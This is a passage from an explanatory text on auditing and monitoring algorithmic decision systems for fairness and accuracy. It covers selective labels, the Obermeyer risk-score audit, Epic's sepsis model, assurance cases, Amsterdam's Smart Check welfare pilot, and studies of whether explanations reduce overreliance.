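| 3 | 14% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 15% | 4.0 |
| 5 | 16% | 7.5 (alarm) |

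No single month is conclusive. Each monthly sample contains only about 80 eligible applicants born abroad, so a month's rate would have to reach about 17% to be distinguishable from chance. Raising h reduces false alarms but delays detection.

Computer scientists have also built runtime monitors, programs that update an estimate of fairness after every decision. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, treat the decision system as an unknown source of events, so their monitors need no access to the model. After each event, a monitor gives a range for the chosen fairness measure, with a confidence level. For a bank, the range for the gap in approval rates between groups might be −2 to 14 percentage points after 500 applications and 4 to 9 after 5,000. In their experiments with lending and college admissions, each update took less than a millisecond.

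A 95% confidence level can mean two things. With a pointwise guarantee, the range has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value at any one moment chosen in advance. Someone who checks the range after every application will probably see a wrong one eventually. With a uniform guarantee, there is at least a 95% chance that the range contains the true value at every moment, including future ones. The bank can then check as often as it likes and act as soon as the range excludes zero, but the ranges are wider.

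Henzinger and colleagues assume that the probabilities behind the events stay fixed. A range calculated from every decision since launch would therefore respond slowly to recent drift. They have published separate monitors for populations that change in response to decisions, but these offer only pointwise guarantees. The monitors for static fairness can only raise a warning, so the official named in the sixth step is still needed.

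Few tools exist for monitoring fairness. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the available monitoring tools were not designed to check fairness and have critical shortcomings when used for it. The paper's own tool extends a monitoring language with conditional probabilities so that users can express fairness measures concisely.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

The subsidy agency can investigate someone it refused, but a lender cannot find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also affects bail, where a court learns how released defendants behave but not how detained ones would have behaved. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research finding that testing credit models only on approved applicants systematically misrepresents the models' accuracy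 and fairness for all applicants.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that if a lender checks equal opportunity only among people it accepted, the measured gap between groups is always zero. Everyone in that calculation got a loan, so the share of good borrowers with a loan is 100% in both groups, however many good borrowers the lender refused.

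One of several partial remedies is to calculate the range in which the error rate must lie. Suppose that a lender accepts 700 of a group's 1,000 applicants, and 630 of them repay. Of the 300 it refuses, an unknown number x would also have repaid, so the false positive rate is x / (630 + x). Since x can be anything from 0 to 300, the rate is between 0% and about 32%, which is too wide a range for most purposes. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) describes research that calculates such bounds under different assumptions about how the organisation selected people. Stronger assumptions narrow the range, but the lender then has to defend them.

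The lender can also fill in the missing outcomes with a second model's predictions. Valdrighi and colleagues show how errors in those predictions distort the comparison. Let r be the share of a group that the lender refuses, and ε the average error of the predictions for refused applicants. For the share of each group who would repay:

measured gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀)

Suppose that both groups would repay equally often, but the lender refuses 40% of group 1 and 10% of group 0, and the predicted repayment rate for refused applicants is 10 percentage points too low in both groups. The estimated repayment rate is then 4 points too low for group 1 and 1 point too low for group 0, so the measured gap is −3 points although the true gap is zero. Another method gives extra weight to accepted applicants who resemble refused ones, but it becomes unreliable when the lender has accepted very few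 such applicants.

The most direct remedy is to accept some people at random. If the lender gives loans to 30 of the 300 people it would have refused, and 15 repay, its best estimates are 150 for x and 19% for the false positive rate. The lender takes on 15 defaults to get these estimates, and the sample is so small that the true rate could easily be anywhere from 13% to 24%.

Random decisions are harder to defend where a mistake could end a life or take away someone's freedom. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues for evaluating a new system using data from existing human decisions. They demonstrated the methods on a criminal justice case.

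### Late outcomes and missing group data

Some outcomes arrive too late to be of much use. A lender that waits two years to see who defaults learns about the model it was using two years ago. It could track missed payments in the first three months instead, but if people in one group more often miss a payment and then catch up, that group will look riskier than it is.

Data on group membership may also be missing. Gursoy and Kakadiaris note a trade-off with privacy, because measuring fairness requires processing demographic data. An organisation can ask people to volunteer the information, or infer it from names and addresses, as Blattner and colleagues did for their credit files. Neither method gives the true gap between groups with certainty, because those who volunteer may differ from those who don't, and the inferences will sometimes be wrong.

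### The audit of a health-care risk score

A biased label is harder to notice than a late one because the records look complete. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that observational data alone cannot show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. It suggests comparing the label with other measures of health, or examining part of the records more closely.

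*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) made such a comparison for a commercial risk score that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, and linked their scores to their diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the extra care, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

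At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients with the same score also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cutoff. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

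The model did not use race, but it underestimated how sick Black patients were because its label was the cost of a patient's care in the following year. The score was well calibrated as a prediction of cost. Among the top 5% of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and his co-authors attribute this gap to unequal access to care and to differences in how the health system treats Black patients.

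To test this explanation, the team trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label, and compared the patients whom each ranked in the top 3%:

| What the model predicts | Their share of all costs | Their share of all chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

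The choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, while the models differed much less in how well they predicted. Doctors, who made the final choice for most candidates, corrected little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers to test a label that combined health and cost. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores under the original label, and 7,758 more under the new one, a reduction of 84%. This trial used existing data, so it does not show whether any patient later received better care.

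A hospital that monitored the score by comparing predicted with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong. The researchers could find the problem without an explanation of any individual score because they had the inputs, the scores and several measures of health, and knew what the manufacturer had trained the model to predict.

### Predictions that change the outcome

Some predictions lead people to act in ways that change the records used to check those predictions. In a made-up example, a hospital model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, raises alerts for 100 patients, 50 of whom would develop sepsis without further treatment. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 30 of those cases. The records then show 20 cases among the 100 alerts, so the model's measured precision is 20%, although it would have been 50% without the further treatment.

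Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, observe that the more harm a predictive model prevents, the less accurate it looks. A hospital that relies only on its measured accuracy might abandon a model that is working.

The hospital could withhold alerts for randomly selected patients and measure the model's accuracy among them, but this may put those patients at risk once doctors have come to rely on the alerts. Tracking deaths avoids this risk, but deaths also vary with the season and with changes in treatment, and they may not fall if doctors ignore an accurate model. A CUSUM test can detect a change in the model's calibration, but simulations suggest that it becomes less effective as doctors trust the model more.

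Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many cases the model has prevented and adding them back:

corrected precision = observed precision − CE / P(A)

P(A) is the share of patients who receive an alert, and CE is the change the model has caused in the share who develop the condition. If doctors treat 60 more patients per 1,000 because of the alerts, and treatment lowers each patient's risk by 50 percentage points, CE is −0.03. The corrected precision is then 0.20 + 0.03 / 0.10 = 0.50, which is the correct value.

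The method depends on an estimate of how well the treatment works, and no test can rule out that an unmeasured difference between treated and untreated patients has distorted that estimate. So far the evidence for the correction comes from simulations, and it covers only yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient.

Acting on a prediction can also produce data that appear to confirm it. Gursoy and Kakadiaris describe policing algorithms that send more officers to areas with many arrests for minor offences, where the extra officers then make more such arrests. Retraining on these records carries the distortion into the next model. Past decisions also shaped the records behind the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* concludes that approving a model before use is not enough when the model then changes the practice around it.

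### A sepsis model in four health systems

A validation of a deployed model shows several of these difficulties. Epic Systems, an American supplier of medical records software, released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of hospitals adopted. Outside researchers later found that it performed poorly. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can tune using data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version.

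In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated the model on 227,091 hospital visits, using scores it had produced in live use. They set each health system's threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases there.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
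| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version of the model outperformed the first at every site, but the results did not transfer well between sites. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The researchers recommend that every hospital validate the model on its own patients.

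The figures also depend on what counts as one prediction. The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, but the table counts each visit once. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two ways of counting on 31,951 other hospital stays. The AUC was 0.86 with each patient's highest score and 0.62 with every score, and precision fell from 14.5% to 4%. The second set of figures is closer to the experience of a nurse who has to respond to each alert. A hospital therefore needs to specify what counts as one prediction when it states the acceptable outcome.

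The label was also imperfect. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so they missed patients whose sepsis nobody treated. Alerts may have prompted some of those orders, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. The sepsis rate did not change noticeably after the hospitals switched versions, which makes a large distortion less likely. In the first hour of a visit, the model gives no reliable score without a blood count, so the study excluded 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

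The team found no major differences in performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity except those explained by how common sepsis was in each group. This finding is weak evidence for small groups. Michigan had only 32 visits with sepsis among Asian patients, and if the model caught 60% of them, the margin of error would be about 17 percentage points. At MetroHealth, the patient's race was unknown for 8% of visits. The team also did not measure whether the model saved lives.

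Most models receive less scrutiny than this. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of hospital AI, reports that 58.1% of American hospitals in a national sample monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, and that most of those did not continuously check for drift. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding by Dolin and colleagues that only about 9% of FDA-approved health-care AI models came with plans for surveillance after release. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found few strong studies of live monitoring, mostly from rich countries and weighted towards radiology.

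### Building an assurance case

An assurance case brings such evidence together so that others can criticise it. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) describes a safety assurance case as an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in its context. The practice comes from safety engineering. According to *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models* (2020), Britain requires assurance cases in its defence, nuclear and rail sectors, and the National Health Service (NHS) requires them for health IT systems.

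A hospital's case for a sepsis alert might contain the following:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The alert is acceptably safe as a prompt for nurses to examine a patient. |
| Context | Adult patients at this hospital, a threshold of 14, enough nurses to answer every alert, and no reliance on the score in the first hour |
| Argument | The main hazards are missed cases and alerts that nurses ignore, and the hospital has reduced the risk from each to an acceptable level. |
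| Evidence | Error counts from local patients, monthly monitoring, records of how nurses responded, and a medical review of what the model relies on |

The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim, and a critic can object to specific parts of it. For example, a critic might accept the error counts but object that the hospital collected them in summer, when it had fewer patients.

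Explanations belong in the last row, as one kind of evidence. Jia and colleagues start from two standard activities in safety engineering. Verification checks that a system meets its specified requirements, and validation checks that it meets the needs of its intended use. Both are difficult for machine learning because nobody has written down exactly what the model should do. Hospitals often use human performance as the standard instead, but doctors disagree with one another and vary over time. An explanation lets doctors examine the model more directly by checking whether its predictions rest on valid clinical factors and agree with medical knowledge. Jia and colleagues applied this approach to a system that advises when to take patients off mechanical ventilation, and showed where the explanations fit into its safety case. They conclude that explanations are valuable but cannot assure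 safety by themselves.

Such a review could have helped with Epic's first sepsis model, which used antibiotics as a predictor. Wong and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the model's poor performance. A doctor who saw antibiotics on a list of important features could have objected that the model was partly detecting infections that other doctors already suspected. The model was a logistic regression, so experts could have read its weights if Epic had made them available. But the hospitals could learn only by counting results, not from a list of features, how many false alerts a nurse would receive and that Michigan and Emory needed different thresholds.

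*The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about health care in general, but adds that the benefits of explanations still need to be proven in practice. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes making explanations a routine part of the NHS's safety process, and acknowledges that their use there is still limited and largely conceptual.

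*E-LENS* (2025) argues that developers should also revise an assurance case continually as the data and the model's performance change, and Jia and colleagues want feedback from daily use to test the assumptions made before release. Those assumptions concern the hospital as well as the model. If the hospital cuts its night staff and nurses can no longer answer every alert, the claim loses its support, even if the model has not changed and every explanation of it is still correct.

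## A readable, bias-tested model that failed in use: Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 the City of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check (*Slimme Check*), a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city made the model readable, tested it for bias, corrected it, showed it to outsiders, measured its results in live use and then abandoned it. Such complete records are rare. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that we still have little evidence on how public-sector AI systems behave inside the organisations that use them.

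The city had good reason to be careful, because a national algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), first written for MIT Technology Review, describes Amsterdam's process without a model. A caseworker reviewed each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could request bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing.

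Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening, flag fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those it flagged. The city projected that it would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to protect applicants from debt, since anyone who receives too much in benefits has to repay the excess.

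### Fifteen features and 3,400 past investigations

The model was an explainable boosting machine, so a reader could examine each feature's contribution separately. It used 15 features, including applicants' assets, their earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, one enforcement employee would then check the flag, a second would investigate, and someone from another department would make the final decision.

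The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found two weaknesses in these data. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers in ordinary practice flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The city also admitted that the label depended on subjective judgement. If caseworkers had wrongly applied it more often to non-Dutch applicants, the model could have learned to do the same.

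### One model with opposite biases

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, calculated several fairness measures for the first version of the model:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrong among those flagged (false discovery rate) | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (false positive share) | 17.68% | 13.70% |
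| Flagged among those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% |

Three of the four measures indicate a bias against non-Dutch applicants. The fourth, the false discovery rate, indicates a bias against Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more likely to be mistakes.

The figures also imply each group's base rate. The false positive share and the false positive rate have the same numerator but different denominators, so dividing the share by the rate gives the proportion of each group that was not worth investigating. For non-Dutch applicants this is 17.68 / 43.88, or 40%, which leaves a base rate of about 60%. For Dutch applicants it is 13.70 / 25.86, or 53%, which leaves about 47%.

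Among 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the model flagged 354 correctly and 177 wrongly, compared with 209 and 137 among 1,000 Dutch applicants. The non-Dutch group had more mistaken flags, but it had so many more correct ones that mistakes made up a smaller share of its flags. The gap in false positive rates is so wide because the non-Dutch group also contained fewer people whom the model could wrongly flag, about 403 compared with 530.

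These base rates apply to the cases in the test and are much too high for Amsterdam's welfare applicants in general. They also depend on the disputed label. If caseworkers were too quick to label non-Dutch applications as worth investigating, the true base rate for that group is below 60% and some of the 354 "correct" flags were mistakes.

European data protection law barred the city from sharing individual records, so the reporters wrote tests that city officials ran on the real data, returning only totals. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers but could not rule this out. The city also failed to reproduce its own split between training and test data, and its new results for the corrected model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain. The overall findings were the same, so the direction of a large gap is more reliable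 than its exact size.

### The city's measure and its correction

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share. Officials wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly across groups, and they thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on the efficiency of the model's predictions.

This measure made the first model look less biased than the false positive rate did. Among all applicants, non-Dutch people were 29% more likely than Dutch people to be wrongly flagged, but among those whose applications were in order, they were 70% more likely. If the city had equalized the shares by lowering the non-Dutch share to 13.70%, non-Dutch applicants whose applications were in order would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for their Dutch counterparts.

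The first test of the model used applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones, and men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers for comparison, which organisations rarely do, and found they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

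To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data, making some cases count for more than others. The numbers in this example are invented, but Amsterdam's weights followed the same pattern. Suppose that 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 45 of 100 Western cases are labelled investigation-worthy. If each of the 60 counts as 0.875 of a case and each of the 45 as about 1.17, both groups have a weighted total of 52.5 investigation-worthy cases. The remaining cases are weighted in the opposite direction, so that each group still adds up to 100. Features that merely indicate nationality are then less useful for predicting the label.

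After the correction, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal. Men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, but the city did not notice because its bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew substantially.

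Lighthouse Reports calls this last result mathematically guaranteed and says that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. That overstates the theorem, which shows only that a model cannot meet all the measures at once when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect. If the city had cancelled a random quarter of the first model's flags on non-Dutch applicants, the share flagged would have fallen from 53% to 40% and the false positive rate from 44% to 33%, bringing both closer to the Dutch figures. The false discovery rate would have stayed at 33%, because a random cut removes correct and mistaken flags in equal proportion.

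This shows that one gap can shrink without another growing, though it would have been a poor policy because it discards correct flags and treats people differently by nationality. A more accurate model could narrow all the gaps. A perfect one would eliminate the gaps in both error measures and reduce the gap in selection rates from 18 percentage points to 13. No theorem implies that correcting for nationality must harm parents, but the reporters found that it did in this particular model.

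### The live pilot

The corrected model did better than caseworkers in internal tests, with a 20% improvement in accuracy, and the city began piloting it on live applications in 2023. Officials had originally planned to start in March. Sources differ on the pilot's exact dates, though all include June and July. The Algorithm Register gives April to July and lists September as the system's end date. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives April to August, and Lighthouse Reports gives June to August.

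The city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch ones. Both biases were the reverse of those in the first test, and the caseworkers were biased against the same groups. According to Lighthouse Reports, the number of investigations mostly increased, while the chance that a flagged application was worth investigating barely changed.

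Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account. It reports that in the city's final evaluation the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Its summary gives no figures to compare with the reporters' analysis of the city's totals. A fair comparison with the old method was difficult because the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, as Lighthouse Reports notes, so the city could not check how they would have screened the same applications.

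The bias results may be inconclusive. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 17% of the women and 14% of the men, roughly the reported ratio. That gap of three percentage points would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so it could be due to chance. The pilot gave the city good reason to doubt that the correction had worked, but weaker evidence that the model was now biased against women.

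Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, announced in late November 2023 that the pilot would stop, and the city council agreed the following April. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the city shelved the project in the fall of 2024, but the newsroom's longer analysis gives the date as November 2023.

### What reading, testing and live measurement found

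The City of Amsterdam expected readability to help. Its guide for developers, *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), says that being able to understand a model is often key to preventing discrimination. Being able to see the variables did lead to changes. In late 2021 the developers presented them to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. The council objected to year of birth, among other things, and the developers removed variables that could discriminate.

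Yet the final model had no curve for sex or nationality that a reader could question. The curve for assets shows how assets affect the score, but not how many women with correct applications have the combination of assets, addresses and past benefits that leads to a flag. Counting them requires data on actual applicants. The first test used such data and revealed the bias against people with non-Western nationalities, which nobody had found by reading the model. But the applications in that test were more than a year old by the summer of 2023, so only the pilot could show how the corrected model treated people who applied then.

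The pilot did not establish the causes. Lighthouse Reports suggests the threshold was too low for a population in which a far smaller share of cases were worth investigating than in the training data. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose the score is a probability, half of the training cases but only 7% of real applications were worth investigating, and the features were equally informative in both. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56 / 0.44, or 1.27. Adjusting for the lower base rate multiplies the odds by 0.07 / 0.93, which gives 0.096, so the model would have been flagging people whose applications had about a 9% chance of being worth investigating.

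In an additive model, this adjustment changes only the baseline, not the curves. Someone who knew both percentages could have made it by hand before the pilot, so readability would have made this fault easy to repair. But the reader needed a fact from outside the model to recognise the fault, as with the asthma rule in the pneumonia model.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected, the applicants may have changed, investigators may have applied the label differently, or the result may have been partly chance. Follow-up checks on a random sample of applications, as in the rent subsidy example, would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

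### Whether the city should have tried

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to improve it, but Groot Wassink thought continuing after such results would have been very hard to justify. Even if statistical tests had found no bias, that might not have settled whether the model was legally discriminatory, because TU/e's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a Dutch research report, says that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure where quantitative methods overlap with the legal test for discrimination.

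Some critics had opposed the project before it produced any results. In March 2022 the Participation Council called for an end to it, arguing that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave a bias against, for example, women with a migration background. De Zwart objected more fundamentally to judging people by data about past behaviour, and asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

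The pilot showed that one model failed at one threshold, which doesn't settle this dispute because a better model might have passed the city's test. But the proportionality objection would apply even to a model with equal error rates, because the city would still process everyone's data to find a small number of cases. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says discrimination can only really be determined once it has occurred. A live pilot therefore exposes some applicants to the harm it is meant to detect.

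Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, replies that stopping was also a choice, since it returned applicants to caseworkers whose decisions the city had found to be biased. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agrees that the existing system discriminates and says the council had always said so. But van der Vliet does not think this justified the model, and says the city should have worked on problems such as the rising cost of living instead. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. It also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but had postponed it several times by June 2025, according to the Pulitzer Center.

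## Do explanations help people catch a model's mistakes?

Under Amsterdam's plan for Smart Check, an enforcement employee would look at every flag before an investigation began. Many organisations likewise use a model's output as advice and leave the decision to a person. This protects applicants only if the person can tell the model's mistakes from its correct outputs. A common argument for explanations is that they make the mistakes easier to spot.

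Appropriate reliance means following a model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) calls accepting a wrong output overreliance and rejecting a correct one underreliance. The tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations is also called automation bias, which *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes as a critical challenge in health care, law and public administration.

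### How an accurate model can leave decisions no better

For a yes-or-no decision, the accuracy of a person and a model together depends on three numbers:

joint accuracy = m × a + (1 − m) × c

Here m is the model's own accuracy, a is the share of its correct outputs that the person follows, and c is the share of its wrong outputs that the person overrules.

Suppose a caseworker working alone decides 74% of applications correctly, and the agency gives her a model that decides 85% correctly. She follows 80% of the model's correct outputs and overrules 40% of its wrong ones. Their joint accuracy is 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.74, the same as when she worked alone. In 100 cases, she catches 6 of the model's mistakes but also overrules 17 of its correct outputs. To do better than the model alone, she would have to catch more mistakes than she adds.

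Explanations could change her behaviour in different ways:

| | Correct outputs followed | Wrong outputs overruled | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 80% | 40% | 74% |
| Explanations that make her more trusting | 90% | 30% | 81% |
| Explanations that help her spot mistakes | 80% | 60% | 77% |

The explanations that only increase the user's trust produce the larger gain, even though she misses more of the model's mistakes with them. They would look better in an experiment that measured only joint accuracy.

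Much of the early evidence that explanations improve people's accuracy doesn't show that they help people catch a model's mistakes. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) lists eight experiments in which explanations improved accuracy, and in every one the model alone did better than the person and the model together. In one experiment, people identifying fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with help, but the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that made people follow the model more often would probably have raised their score. A more recent study of doctors' decisions about strep throat, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, gave participants only correct advice, so it can't show whether explanations help anyone catch an error.

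### People who could read the model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the model used either two features or eight. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so differences between groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

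People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people with an eight-feature black-box model followed theirs, even though everyone would have done better on average by copying their model's predictions.

To test whether people could catch a large error, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced the apartment because it added the full amount for every bathroom. Participants who saw the model's coefficients corrected this price less than those who did not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

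The researchers suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before seeing the model, and those who saw the coefficients were no worse than the others at correcting it. In the fourth, they were worse again, unless they saw a message pointing out the unusual combination. With that message, everyone corrected the model more, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared.

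The researchers could design this trap because they had read the coefficients and seen how much the model added to the predicted price for an extra bathroom. In Caruana's asthma example, too, the fault was found by reading the model. Reading a model helps someone who is searching for general faults, but it may not help someone who has to judge one case quickly, and can even hinder them.

### Explanations added to advice

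Bansal and colleagues chose tasks at which people and models were about equally good, so that blindly trusting the model would not be a good strategy. In the first task, crowd workers decided whether each of 50 beer reviews was positive or negative. Each condition had about 100 workers, who earned a bonus if they got more than 90% right, which they could not do just by copying the model.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
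|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| Model alone | 84% |
| People who see the model's answer and its confidence | 89% |
| People who also see the words that mattered most, according to LIME | 88% |

People and the model together did better than either alone, which shows that human review can improve results. Adding explanations to the confidence score produced no further measurable improvement. Results were similar for book reviews and for logic questions from a law school admission test, for which a researcher wrote the explanations by hand.

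On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the model's answer raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see those mistakes for themselves and so learned to rely on the model less.

A confidence score may be hard to improve on because it indicates how likely the model is to be right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar point about an experiment by Lai and Tan on deceptive hotel reviews. People who knew the model's accuracy were better than people who saw heatmaps at recognising when the model was more likely than they were to be right. The paper suggests this is because accuracy relates the model's advice to the truth, while a heatmap does not. Accuracy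 comes from counting how often the model is right, so the measurements an organisation makes for monitoring can also help the people who use the model.

People can also rely too little on a model. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes a hotel review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people answered first, then saw the advice of a model that was right 86% of the time. When the model disagreed with them, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. Buijsman reports that their accuracy was 55.5% without the model and 53.9% with it, but these figures are hard to reconcile with the others. The model was about 30 percentage points more accurate than the participants, so switching to its answer in a random 28% of disagreements should have raised their accuracy by more than eight points. The reluctance to switch is therefore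 better evidence of underreliance than the apparent fall in accuracy.

### Doctors and biased models

Crowd workers might miss mistakes that a professional would catch. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested professionals in a randomised study of 457 American clinicians, who diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Their accuracy without a model was 73.0%. An ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with an explanation. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with an explanation. Explanations therefore did not prevent most of the loss in accuracy, and the difference of about two points could easily have been chance.

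Other medical studies find that a model's advice matters much more than its explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies at low risk of bias. In one of those, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the model's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The further gain from the map was not statistically significant.

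In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs for a series of patients. A model's suggestion strongly influenced the doses, but adding a list of important features did not increase that influence. Doctors who found the explanations useful were no more or less likely to have been influenced by them, so a hospital cannot find out whether explanations work by asking its staff whether they find them useful.

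### When a better model makes people careless

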